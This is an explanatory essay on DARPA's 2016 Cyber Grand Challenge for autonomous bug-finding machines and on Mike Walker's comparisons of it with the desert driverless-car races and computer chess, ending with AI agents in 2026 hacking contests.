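# How Mike Walker Compared the Cyber Grand Challenge with Deep Blue and DARPA's Self-Driving Car Races

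## Mike Walker and the Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) was a contest in which computers found and repaired software flaws without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, announced it in October 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines competed in the final. Each searched a series of unfamiliar programs for flaws, proved to a referee that the flaws were real and wrote corrected versions, while the other six attacked it. Mike Walker, a DARPA program manager, launched the contest and ran it to the end.

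Walker spent much of his earlier career on several "red teams", groups that break into a client's computer systems with permission so that the client can fix the weaknesses. This work included tests of America's financial and energy infrastructure, according to the speaker's biography for *Machine vs. Machine* (2015), his conference talk on the CGC's first year. He also played competitive hacking games at the highest level, set problems for the best known of them and mentored a high school's security competition club. He joined DARPA in January 2013. Program managers there serve limited terms, and in his closing speech at the CGC, Walker invited hackers in the audience to follow him into the job, according to the Department of Defense's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity*. He later became a senior director at Microsoft Research. His profile there, *Mike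 Walker*, lists two projects, one that inspects the memory of cloud computers for threats and another that lets software developers test their own code automatically.

### The problem: a year to fix a flaw

A software flaw is most dangerous while the people who could fix it do not know it exists. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day because no patch exists when an attacker first uses it. In July 2016, Walker told reporters that intruders could use an unknown flaw for an average of 312 days before anyone else discovered it, according to Cheryl Pellerin of the Defense Department's news service. Software vendors then took a median of about 24 days to issue a patch. Walker put the whole delay at about a year, though adding a mean to a median gives only a rough total. He said both times were already falling.

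DARPA's standard example was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. It sat in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it in 2014, and by then it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers, according to DARPA's *Top Teams' Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (2016). Walker blamed the delay on manual work, since people had to find the flaw, understand it, write the patch and decide when to install it. He wanted machines to do all of this in minutes or seconds. When DARPA (2013) announced the contest, Walker said that if it succeeded, the term for a new attack might change "from zero-day to zero-second".

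### Capture the flag for machines

Human experts already had a way to measure this skill. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), each team receives a computer running the same set of flawed programs. A team that finds a flaw can fix its own copy and exploit the flaw to break into the other teams' computers. Each break-in gives the team a secret piece of data, the flag, which it hands to the organisers as proof. The DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas hosts the longest-running annual CTF, and Walker was once on a team that qualified for it. The CGC used the same kind of contest, but without human players.

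Entrants had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds software flaws, proves they exist and repairs them with no human help. These systems drew on program analysis, which uses software to study other software, for example to find inputs that make it fail. The two most important techniques were fuzzing and symbolic execution. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on altered inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out what value would send the program down a particular path. Team Shellphish (2017) explained in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* why their entry used both. Fuzzing can handle fairly large programs but gets stuck at exacting checks, such as a password, which symbolic execution can pass. Symbolic execution, however, struggles as programs grow.

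DARPA made the task easier by building a small operating system for the contest, called DECREE. Programs request services from an operating system through system calls, and anyone who wants to analyse a program by symbolic execution must first model what each call does. Linux has more than 300 system calls. DECREE had seven, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait, claim memory, release memory and ask for a random number (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, *Mechanical Phish*, 2018). Programs could not save files. DECREE was also incompatible with all other software, which made it a safe place to experiment. Many members of Team Shellphish thought that DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time.

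In October 2013 DARPA opened the field to a few teams that it funded and to anyone else willing to pay their own way. The contest began in earnest in June 2014, when DARPA released DECREE. Eventually 104 teams registered, and 28 of them reached the qualifier after two dry runs.

### The qualifier, June 2015

On 3 June 2015 DARPA gave all 28 systems the same 131 programs and 24 hours to work on them. A typical human contest at the time had about 10 programs and lasted 48 hours (DARPA 2015). The systems received only the compiled programs that a computer runs, not the source code that people write. Each program contained at least one deliberate flaw. The teams could restart a system that broke down but could not pass it anything they had learned about the programs.

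The qualifier had a lower standard of proof than the final. In the qualifier, an input that crashed a program was enough to prove a flaw. Attackers usually want more than a crash, and in the final a machine had to supply a proof of vulnerability, an input showing the referee that the flaw gave an attacker specific control over the program.

Patching flaws counted for more than proving they existed. A system earned nothing on a program it had failed to patch, and it lost points if the patched version ran slowly or no longer worked properly. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) shows how much slow patches could hurt a team's score. The company's system patched 94 of the 131 programs and ranked second in the number of flaws found. But its patched programs used a median of 76% more processor time than the originals, far more than the company had expected from its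 own tests, and it finished ninth when only seven teams advanced.

Walker paid close attention to how the systems patched flaws. A system could wrap a whole program in protective checks, which required no understanding of any particular flaw but slowed the program down, or it could make a small repair exactly where the flaw was, which took expertise. Walker told reporters that the qualifying machines had made "very effective" repairs of the second kind, and that these had helped persuade DARPA to go on to the second year.

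Together, the entrants fixed all 590 flaws that the contest's developers knew of in the 131 programs. This result counts the best patch from any entrant for each flaw, and Walker stressed that no single machine had come close to fixing them all.

Pellerin also reported Walker's figure that the machines had "individually" found and proved at least one serious flaw in 73% of the qualifier's programs, or about 96. The machines did not each reach that score, though the wording suggests they did. By the entrants' own counts, Trail of Bits found flaws in 65 programs, just under half, and only one entrant did better. Shellphish, which qualified, crashed 42.

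Counts for the whole field fit Walker's 73% much better. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), by the group that then ran the DEF CON contest, put the 28 teams' joint total at more than 99 programs, and Team Shellphish put the share of programs crashed in the qualifier at about 70%. Both are close to 73%, though neither matches exactly. Walker's figure almost certainly means that in 73% of the programs, at least one of the 28 machines found and proved a flaw.

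### The final, August 2016

DARPA gave each of the seven finalists $750,000 to prepare and a supercomputer with about 1,000 processor cores. The day before the contest, the teams loaded their systems and lost all contact with them. During the contest, the machines stood on a stage in the Paris hotel, disconnected from every network. A robot carried the only data out on Blu-ray discs, according to Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The teams watched from couches near the stage.

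The game ran for 96 rounds. The Register (2016) gave their length as 270 seconds, with 30-second breaks, and the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, puts the whole game at just over nine hours. The machines received new programs as the day went on, 82 in all. In each round they could submit patches for their own copies and proofs of vulnerability against their rivals' copies, and DARPA scored them on keeping programs running, keeping them secure and breaking into the others. The final scores were close:

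| Machine | Team | Makers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | Start-up from Carnegie Mellon University | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx | GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | 262,036 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | Engineers at Raytheon, a defence contractor | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | University of California, Berkeley, with Syracuse University and Cyberhaven | 247,534 |
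| Jima | CSDS | Two researchers at the University of Idaho | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt | Four CTF players from Athens, Georgia | 236,248 |

Mayhem's makers won $2 million, Xandra's $1 million, and Mechanical Phish's $750,000. Pellerin puts the contest's total cost to DARPA at $55 million, while Microsoft Research puts it at $58 million.

The ranking is a poor guide to which machine was best at finding flaws. Mayhem won even though it broke down about halfway through and was offline for most of the second half. Mechanical Phish captured the most flags, 402 against Mayhem's 187, but came third. Its team, Shellphish, later calculated that a machine that connected and then did nothing would have scored 255,678, slightly more than Mechanical Phish did. Installing a patch took a program out of service for a round, and so few programs were successfully attacked that most of Mechanical Phish's patches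 lost it more points than they saved. The calculation assumes that rivals would have attacked the idle machine in the same way, but the team thought it unlikely that they had held many attacks back.

Over the day, the machines wrote 421 replacement programs. They proved flaws in 20 of the 82 programs, according to a count by Chris Eagle quoted in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017), a post to a security mailing list. In at least five of those 20, the machines found unintentional flaws. Most of the flaws were of one well-understood type, in which a program writes past the end of a space in memory called the stack.

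DARPA had also modelled six of the programs on famous bugs from the past. Six of the seven machines patched the copy of Heartbleed, and six patched the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003. Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* that the patches took minutes.

### The crackaddr bug

The result Walker singled out came from another of the six, which involved a bug in crackaddr, a function that reads email addresses in Sendmail, an email server dating from 1983. Crackaddr copies an address into a space of fixed size and keeps a marker near the end of that space to leave room to close any open brackets. The marker moves forward at a closing bracket but, in one case, fails to move back at the opening bracket before it. After enough pairs of brackets, the marker passes the end of the space, and the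 address overwrites adjacent memory.

Mark Dowd, a security researcher, found the bug in 2002 by reading the code. In 2011 another researcher, Thomas Dullien, cited it as a flaw that automatic analysis could not find, because a tool would have to follow the marker through an enormous number of possible character sequences. The bug became a standard test for such tools.

DARPA's version was in play from round 33 to round 47. Lunge Technology's *Challenge Information* records every attempt on it. Three machines began submitting proofs in round 34 and kept failing until the end, and a fourth failed occasionally. Mechanical Phish succeeded against four rivals in round 46 and five in round 47, the program's last. Walker told Communications of the ACM that this was "a huge thing" because researchers had published papers asking why nobody could find the bug automatically.

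It may have been a little less than that, because DARPA's post-mortem, as the security blogger mechanicalnull noted, attributes the proof, with some caution, to the fuzzer in Mechanical Phish. Dullien's challenge concerned tools that reason about code, and a fuzzer works largely by trial and error. The blogger later ran a newer fuzzer on the contest version of the program, using one laptop core and a list of command words extracted from the program. One run of about six hours found nothing, and the next found a crash within about an hour. Still, Mechanical Phish produced a working proof for an unfamiliar program without human help, as the contest required.

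DEF CON's organisers invited Mayhem to play in their contest for human teams, which began the next day. According to DARPA (2016), Walker predicted that any result better than last place "would be shocking". Mayhem came last of the 15 teams.

Walker explained the CGC to the public by comparing it with DARPA's races for driverless vehicles and with computer chess. Among the races, he chiefly used the 2005 desert race, which a car called Stanley won. His chess examples ranged from the first all-machine tournament in 1970 to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997.

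## The comparison with DARPA's self-driving car races

DARPA began offering prizes for driverless vehicles after Congress set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile (229 km) route through the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004, with a $1 million prize for the fastest to finish in under ten hours. DARPA (2006) told Congress that the best vehicle covered about 7 miles.

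DARPA doubled the prize and tried again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles of desert near Primm, Nevada. This time 23 vehicles started and five finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg converted by a Stanford University team, won in just under seven hours, at an average of 19.1 mph. Carnegie Mellon's two entries, Sandstorm and H1ghlander, finished 11 and 20 minutes later. The fifth finisher, a 16-ton truck called TerraMax, took nearly 13 hours, exceeding the time limit, according to Space Daily's *DARPA Autonomous Vehicle Race Proves What's Possible* (2005). Of the 18 vehicles that dropped out, 16 went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. The improvement was large, but some accounts of the CGC exaggerate it. In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast episode from Mayhem's makers, Vamosi wrongly says that all but one vehicle finished in 2005. DARPA held a third contest in 2007, in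 a model town.

### How Walker used the comparison

Walker compared the CGC with these races from the start. In the October 2013 announcement he called them "the dawn of the self-driving car revolution" and said DARPA intended a similar revolution for information security. That December he told reporters that program analysis seemed ready to move from the lab into the field, as InformationWeek's *DARPA Cyber Defense Challenge* reported.

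He explained the parallel more fully to The Verge in June 2015, for *DARPA’s million-dollar search for software that can defend itself*. Program analysis, he said, "is right now where vehicle automation was then". It could solve interesting problems in the lab, but nobody had made it work in practice as an autonomous system. He expected that after a first contest of this kind, "everybody tears everything down and starts over". A month later, after the qualifier, he predicted that "a security automation community" would emerge from the CGC, according to *DARPA’s quest for automated bug-hunters is heating up* (2015).

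Walker also used the races to keep expectations low. In the summary of his August 2015 conference talk, he wrote that the vehicles of 2004 had not been ready for the highway, and that the first automated defence systems would likewise be unable to protect working networks or compete seriously with human experts. In July 2016, reporters asked about the winning machine's chances against the human teams at DEF CON. Walker replied that Stanley had earned its place in the Smithsonian, "but it does not belong on an F1 ...", according to Nextgov's *It’ll Be Brains vs. Bots in Vegas Cyberwar Sponsored by the Pentagon* (2016).

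On the day of the final, Walker compared the Cyber Grand Challenge with the Wright brothers' first flight. That flight "didn't go very far", he said in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), but it started a chain of events that soon made the world a much smaller place. Tony Tether, DARPA's director in 2005, had made the same comparison about the desert race, and some people later called a driverless trip in 2015 a "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wrights' flight. The comparison fits almost any first success, so it gives little idea of how soon a prototype will become useful.

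Stanley was a better comparison, and Walker returned to it in his closing speech. He said the CGC machines were "just like Stanley", a car that was full of computing and sensing equipment and could not drive on streets or handle traffic, yet had redefined what was possible.

Together, these remarks form the argument that a prize contest held under simplified conditions shows that something is possible. The builders then discard their first prototypes, and the community that formed around the contest builds successors that people can use.

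### The desert and DECREE

The 2005 race supports the first part of the argument well. *Computerized Car Is Champ* (Orenstein, 2005) quotes Sebastian Thrun, the leader of the Stanford team, as saying, "The impossible has been achieved." DARPA had simplified the task by starting the vehicles at five-minute intervals to keep them apart and choosing a route with no city traffic. The task was still difficult, because the route had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees and ended in a steep, narrow pass with a sheer drop on one side. DARPA also kept the exact route secret until two hours before the start, so no team could rehearse it. The CGC likewise used a simplified environment, DECREE, and programs that were unfamiliar to the competitors.

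Some hackers at the 2015 DEF CON conference thought DECREE made the problem artificially easy. Defense One's *Hackers to Military* (2015) compared its seven system calls with the 200 that a team in the regular DEF CON contest might use. Michael Bilzor, an instructor at the US Naval Academy, said constraining the problem was "the only way to get the automated systems to play". He thought machines were probably at least a decade from finding and exploiting every kind of flaw on any computer and operating system. Another hacker, who was helping to run the human contest, objected to the choice of flaws. Most of the flaws in the CGC involved corrupted memory. The contest left out logic errors, where a program does what its code says but not what its programmers wanted. A machine would struggle to tell such an error from intended behaviour or from a planted back door.

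That June, Walker had already explained, "We needed a desert to play in." DECREE kept the experiment safe and gave the first prototypes a simple environment, much as DARPA had started its self-driving cars in the desert rather than in city traffic.

The finalists accepted this defence. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who built Mechanical Phish, wrote that the CGC's machines would do as badly on real software as the first desert vehicles would have done in a city. They also explained that the small number of system calls mattered less than it seemed, because modelling hundreds of them was mostly tedious engineering. DARPA removed much of that work but kept the problems that needed new scientific advances, such as finding a good way to choose which of a program's many paths to explore. A member of Mayhem's team similarly told Vamosi that DARPA wanted to compare the quality of the teams' search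 methods rather than how well each team had coped with the quirks of Linux.

This is a good answer to the complaint about system calls, but a poor one to the complaint about logic errors. Logic errors are a different kind of problem, as traffic is for a car, and success in the desert gave no evidence that a machine could deal with them. The hackers were right that the contest could prove little, but that was no reason not to hold it, and Walker did not claim it could prove more. In 2016 he told MIT Technology Review, for its article *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker*, that it was unclear whether the contest's techniques would work on real software.

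The two contests also differed in who paid. Teams in the 2005 desert race could not charge their expenses to a government contract, whereas DARPA helped pay for all seven CGC finalists. The CGC is therefore weaker evidence than the desert race of what a prize can achieve by itself.

### What happened to the prototypes

Walker said that tearing everything down is what "universally" happens after a first contest, but the record is more mixed. The makers of Sandstorm, which went farthest in 2004, evidently thought the failed prototype worth improving, and a later version finished second in 2005 (Science News Explores' *Robots on the Road, Again* puts it third, contrary to DARPA's results).

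Walker's description better fits the vehicles that came after 2005. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009, which later became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By 2016 the project was testing Lexus SUVs and its own small pod-like car, Firefly, rather than a rebuilt Stanley. A year later it had moved on to Chrysler minivans with what Waymo (2020) described as far more sophisticated technology.

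At least one important component from the CGC stayed in use after the contest. Mechanical Phish had about 100,000 lines of code, and some 70,000 of them belonged to angr, a program-analysis framework that the team's laboratory had developed. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues wrote that preparing for the contest made angr much faster and more reliable, and that other laboratories and companies went on to use it. The team threw away much less than Walker had predicted, perhaps because parts of a program are easier to reuse than parts of a car.

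Thrun's Stanford team went on to form the core of Google's self-driving car project, according to The Verge. This is the strongest evidence for Walker's claim that a contest produces the builders of its successors. It is weaker evidence that a contest creates a community, because although DARPA published every team's technical paper in 2005, the work of turning the race cars into a working taxi happened largely at one wealthy company. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, raised $16 billion in one funding round in February 2026, roughly 300 times what DARPA spent on the whole CGC. Walker hoped for something more open. He spoke of an "open technology revolution", and DARPA planned to keep all the software that the rival machines wrote on a public server permanently.

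### An opponent

Walker himself told reporters in July 2016 that autonomy is easy to see in a vehicle, but in computer security it happens inside the logic and memory of machines, "and it's an adversarial pursuit". He mentioned this difference mainly to explain why the CGC would be hard to watch, but it also limits the comparison more seriously than anything the hackers said about DECREE.

Stanley faced no deliberate deception in the Mojave, but in the CGC final the machines could analyze one another's patches for weaknesses, and Mayhem's makers had programmed it to bluff. When Mayhem found an input that crashed a program but could not turn it into a working attack, it sent the input to its rivals anyway. The team's captain, Alex Rebert, told Vamosi they hoped the other machines would detect the crash, treat it as a serious threat and waste effort on a patch. Mayhem also sent meaningless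 traffic to confuse them.

A car that can cross a stretch of desert will probably still be able to cross it a year later, but a cyber defence may stop working in that time because attackers have studied it or acquired the same tools. Walker told Nextgov that misuse of the tools would not be feasible if everyone could use the technology, "because the bugs that could be found will already have been patched". That holds only if defenders run the tools and install the patches before attackers exploit the bugs. The history of driverless cars offers no evidence on this point, because no one was competing to turn the cars against their owners.

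### Were the cars driving "all on their own" in 2016?

In his closing speech, Walker said that cars using technology descended from Stanley and its competitors were now driving on America's streets "all on their own", and that the revolution was arriving "right now". The cars did steer themselves, but people still supervised them.

Google's fleet of 58 vehicles drove 170,000 miles in August 2016, the month of the speech, and software drove 126,000 of them, according to Waymo's *A record month in miles* (2016). The vehicles still carried test drivers. In a monthly report from that January, Google (2016) defined autonomous mode as software driving the vehicle while the test drivers kept their hands off the controls. In November 2017, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said the company's vehicles had until then operated on public roads "with a test driver at the wheel", as quoted in The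 Drive's *Waymo Is Already Running Self-Driving Cars With No One Behind the Wheel*.

At least one exception came in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in a Firefly with nobody in the driver's seat. The car, which had a top speed of 25 mph, took him from a park to a doctor's office. Waymo (2017) called it the first fully self-driving trip on public roads. Walker could have cited the ride as proof that a driverless trip was possible, but one trip did not amount to a revolution on the streets and highways.

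Stanley had some supervision in the 2005 race, because a DARPA crew followed each vehicle with a remote emergency stop. But it had no one inside, and in that respect it was more independent than most of its descendants in 2016, which carried a person because they drove among people they could hurt.

### From the desert to a taxi service

Waymo began testing cars with nobody at the wheel in Arizona in October 2017. On 8 October 2020, exactly 15 years after Stanley's win, it opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Existing members of its ride service could use it first, followed over the next few weeks by anyone with the app. The Nation Thailand's *Waymo to launch fully driverless service to the public* (2020) called it a first. Mahan's ride had taken place ten years after Stanley's win.

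Waymo took about five more years to grow to a large scale. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026. By the end of October, it operated in 15 US cities. In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that September, about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

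Even these cars sometimes need human help. Hubbard counted 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026 when Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car, or about four for every 100 rides. It is also unclear whether the service has paid for itself. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the same three months, on revenue of $372 million.

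Self-driving cars took 15 years to go from prototype to public use and about 20 to reach large-scale use. A 15-year interval starting at the CGC final would end in 2031, but Walker never made such a forecast. When reporters asked in July 2016 how long it would take machines to beat people at breaking into networks, he said, "I don't know", and added that DARPA was still trying to prove that autonomy in this field existed at all.

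## The comparison with computer chess

When Walker talked about machines one day matching the best human hackers, he turned to chess, which, unlike driverless cars, had a human champion to beat. Most people associate computer chess with Deep Blue. In May 1997 it became the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match under standard tournament conditions, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Walker's closest parallel was an earlier and much more modest event, the first chess tournament for computers only, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held in New York in 1970.

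Well before the CGC final, Walker named the 1970s contests between chess programs as an inspiration, according to AFCEA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Aims to Create Computing Revolution*. After the final, he told *Communications of the ACM* that DARPA had wanted to follow "in the tradition of reasoning machines" such as Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM system that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The distant goal was for a descendant of the CGC's prototypes to "compete with the world's best". DARPA had begun by giving the machines "a league of their own", as the ACM had done for chess programs in 1970. Walker said the ACM's tournament "gave rise to top competition machines".

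The machines needed a separate league because, as Walker had warned, the first ones would be no match for human experts. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) set a higher eventual aim than Walker's: reasoning abilities "exceeding those of human experts".

The phrase "Deep Blue versus Kasparov moment" comes from The Verge's reporter, not Walker. The reporter used it in June 2015 to describe a match that DARPA might want to stage some day.

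### The 1970 tournament

Six programs played three rounds at the New York Hilton, starting on 31 August. Five ran on computers elsewhere, and operators relayed the moves by telephone. At least one computer almost always had problems, so the three games of a round were rarely all in progress at once. In the first game to finish, the audience laughed as one program made the worst possible eighth and ninth moves, according to Newborn (2020) in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*. CHESS 3.0, written by students at Northwestern University, won all its games.

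The ACM repeated the tournament every year until 1994. Newborn gives these events major credit for Kasparov's eventual defeat. He helped organise the first one, so he is not a neutral source, but others also saw the tournaments help. According to Jonathan Schaeffer's history for ChessBase, David Levy, a chess master who became the commentator in 1971, noticed that the programmers chatted during games and went home with each other's ideas. One such idea was iterative deepening, in which a program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, instead of going straight to a fixed depth. It took programs from strong amateur play almost to master level in a year or two.

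Walker's parallel has a problem, because the builders of chess computers met every summer for 25 years and DARPA held the CGC only once. DARPA released the machines' code and later ran a related contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, but it did not bring the same builders back every year.

Chess programs had also played people before they had a league. Mac Hack, by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, won a prize for weaker players at a local tournament in 1967. It was probably the strongest program of its time, but Greenblatt did not enter it in the all-machine tournament in 1970. He was busy, and he thought it was better for the field if anyone could enter a program in a local tournament whenever it was ready. He granted that all-machine events might attract sponsors.

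Greenblatt's objection applies less to hacking. People could easily match a weak chess program against weak human players under the same rules. The CGC's machines handled only software written for DECREE, so they would have needed a special contest in any case.

### Measuring strength by opponents

Walker also looked to chess because hacking is "an adversarial domain", as he told reporters in July 2016. In such domains, he said, the way to build a metric, "like the Elo rating in chess", is to see which opponents you can defeat (CyberScoop's *You say you want a revolution*). Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who designed the CGC's scoring, explain in *House Rules* that no technique can list every exploitable flaw in a program. They therefore had to treat security as "a relative, not absolute metric", based on the attacks that actually succeed.

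The Elo system turns results into numbers. If a player has rating A and the opponent has rating B, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After each game the player's rating rises if the actual score was better than E and falls if it was worse.

Schaeffer rates the programs of 1970 at roughly 1400. Against a champion rated 2800, about Kasparov's level in 1997, the 1,400-point gap gives such a program an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(1400/400)), or about 0.0003 per game. That is one win, or two draws, in about 3,160 games. Schaeffer rates today's best programs at almost 4000. Against an opponent rated 4000, the same champion could expect about one point in 1,000 games.

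The formula uses only the difference between ratings. If everyone in a group gained 500 points, every prediction about games within the group would stay the same. Ratings from two groups that never play each other therefore cannot be compared. Chess programs could be placed on the human scale because some of them played rated human players. Greenblatt remembered Mac Hack's official rating as 1523.

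The CGC's machines had no such link to human players, and their scores were not Elo ratings. In each round of the final, a machine's score for each program was

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

| Factor | Range | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | Whether the program still worked and how much time and memory it used. The worse result counted. |
| Security | 1 or 2 | 2 if no rival broke into the program, 1 if any did. |
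| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine broke into. |

A machine that kept a program running perfectly, resisted every attack and broke into three of its six rivals earned 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 300 points out of a possible 400. A machine that left a program alone earned 200 points if nobody broke in and 100 if somebody did. DARPA added up these scores over all programs and rounds.

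The totals show how the seven machines ranked against each other, since all seven faced the same programs under the same rules, but not how they compared with human teams, because none played that game. The totals also depended on the number of programs in play and the skill of the rivals. For example, a badly flawed program got full marks for security if none of the other six machines could break into it.

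This last effect was large. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) worked through DARPA's data round by round and estimated that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 and come third. Mayhem, the winner, scored only about 4.5% more. The estimate is close to Team Shellphish's and rests on similar assumptions.

A machine that did nothing in the qualifier scored zero. DARPA tested every program there against attacks that the program's authors knew would work. It dropped those attacks for the final because it expected the machines to keep changing their programs in response to each other. Price and colleagues later wrote that keeping the attacks might have better shown how well the machines patched.

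*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of such scoring methods, treats the do-nothing result as a warning that reducing security to one number can reward bad security. fuzyll thought the design was sound and blamed the difficulty of the problem and the unfinished machines. Both have a point. Walker's principle works well in chess, where a player who does nothing loses on time. In the CGC, a passive machine was in danger only if its opponents were good at attacking, and they broke into few of the programs.

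### Why hacking is harder than chess

In August 2015 Walker told Defense One that capture the flag was a better test of artificial intelligence than chess or checkers, because "you have to do binary reverse engineering the entire time", which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. A chess program starts with the complete rules and can list every legal move in any position, whereas a cyber reasoning system gets an unfamiliar program and must discover what inputs it accepts and what they do, while its opponents race to do the same. "To even explore the state space," Walker said, "I have to be able to synthesize logic." The state space is the set of all situations the program can get into.

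The difference affects how much a faster computer helps. Newborn estimates that each extra level of search in chess takes about four times as long, so a computer 1,000 times faster can look about five levels deeper. There is no such simple relationship between speed and search depth when the machine must first find out what the moves are.

Hackers can also hide things from each other. In this respect hacking is closer to poker than to chess, where both players see the whole board. One finalist in the CGC planted an easy flaw in most of its patched programs. The flaw looked exploitable in ordinary analysis tools, but an attacker could not reach it on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it, according to Price and colleagues.

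Walker himself asked whether machines "have a chance at all" if they could not beat people at go or poker. Go soon stopped being a good example, because in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. By that July, Walker was listing AlphaGo alongside Deep Blue and Watson as a precedent. In January 2017, a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player, no-limit poker.

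Go and poker also have fixed, known rules, so these wins did not refute his argument about reverse engineering. But they showed that a list of games that machines could not yet win was a poor guide to how long people would stay ahead.

### Mayhem against the human teams

The CGC came closest to a match with people when Mayhem entered the 2016 DEF CON contest. According to ExecutiveGov, Walker said beforehand, "We certainly don't expect any machine to win." Once DARPA knew that Mayhem would play, he predicted it would finish last, but he planned to watch the first few minutes, "when automation can have an advantage".

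His forecast was right. In the organisers' final scores (LegitBS, 2016), PPP, a team with roots at Carnegie Mellon, won with 113,555 points. Mayhem came 15th out of 15 with 72,047, which was 1,321 behind the 14th-placed team's 73,368. Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* gives a gap of only 300 points, but that podcast comes from Mayhem's makers, and the organisers' figures are the better source. The organisers had recalculated the scores after the event because their system had failed to rerun successful attacks in later rounds. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams many times during the game.

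The gap may still make Mayhem look closer to the human teams than it was. The organisers had adopted the CGC's format that year, including a penalty for patching. If their scoring also rewarded passive teams as the CGC's did, all 15 teams would have collected many points that didn't depend on skill.

On the other hand, Mayhem played with a serious handicap. Each team received a record of the network traffic reaching its programs, which was valuable because it contained the other teams' attacks. In the DEF CON version, the sender and receiver labels were reversed. Human players noticed and corrected them, but Mayhem could not because nobody had designed it to look for mistakes in the game itself. Rebert, the team's captain, spent much of one night fixing the problem, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes. The result understates what Mayhem could do with a correct record, and includes some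 human help.

Vamosi's guests blamed the fault on secrecy. DARPA had worried that details of its system might leak, so the DEF CON organisers had to build a separate one that was supposed to behave identically, and they had little chance to test it with Mayhem. Ned, who belonged to both PPP and Mayhem's team, said he still did not know how Mayhem would have done on equal terms.

The kind of game also affected the result. The human teams had to learn DECREE, which Mayhem's makers had worked with for two years. But the DEF CON contest had about a dozen very hard programs, while the CGC had dozens of mostly easier ones. Fewer, harder programs suited people better than a machine whose main advantage was speed.

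Mayhem did have one striking success. PPP had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place. George Hotz, a well-known hacker on the team, thought it would be annoying to exploit and was still working on it when Mayhem attacked PPP through the same bug. The multi-stage attack scrambled the program's saved variables and then used the bug again in a different way. PPP also sometimes copied Mayhem's patches because its members trusted the machine's code not to contain a hidden back door.

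Another team, evidently Shellphish, brought its CGC machine to help its human players and finished tenth. Shellphish was the only CGC finalist to appear under its own name in that position. Rebert pointed out that with such mixed teams, nobody can tell whether the people or the system deserves the credit.

### Machines on their own in 2026

AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, have since replaced systems like Mayhem in contests with people. At least two contests in 2026 let AI compete as a separate entrant.

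In April, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, entered a team of agents in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States. The other ten teams each had eight students and had won a regional contest. All 11 defended computer networks against professional hackers. Anthropic's team had up to 32 agents and little help from employees, and it finished seventh, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). The article concludes that AI cannot yet match the country's most promising students. This conclusion is a little harsh, as the agents finished ahead of four of the student teams.

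The ranking is inexact, however. Two of the professionals attacked the agents while their colleagues attacked the students, and by Walker's principle, teams that faced different opponents are hard to compare. Those two also relied so heavily on Claude that they sometimes went out for food while it kept working.

In July, an "AI hacker" came 18th in the general division at the final of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026), a report on the Korean news site Newsway. It was the first AI hacker to compete in a Korean final. The report calls the result disappointing and says that skill in combining several AI models decided who won, so the leading human teams were evidently using AI too.

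### People with AI tools

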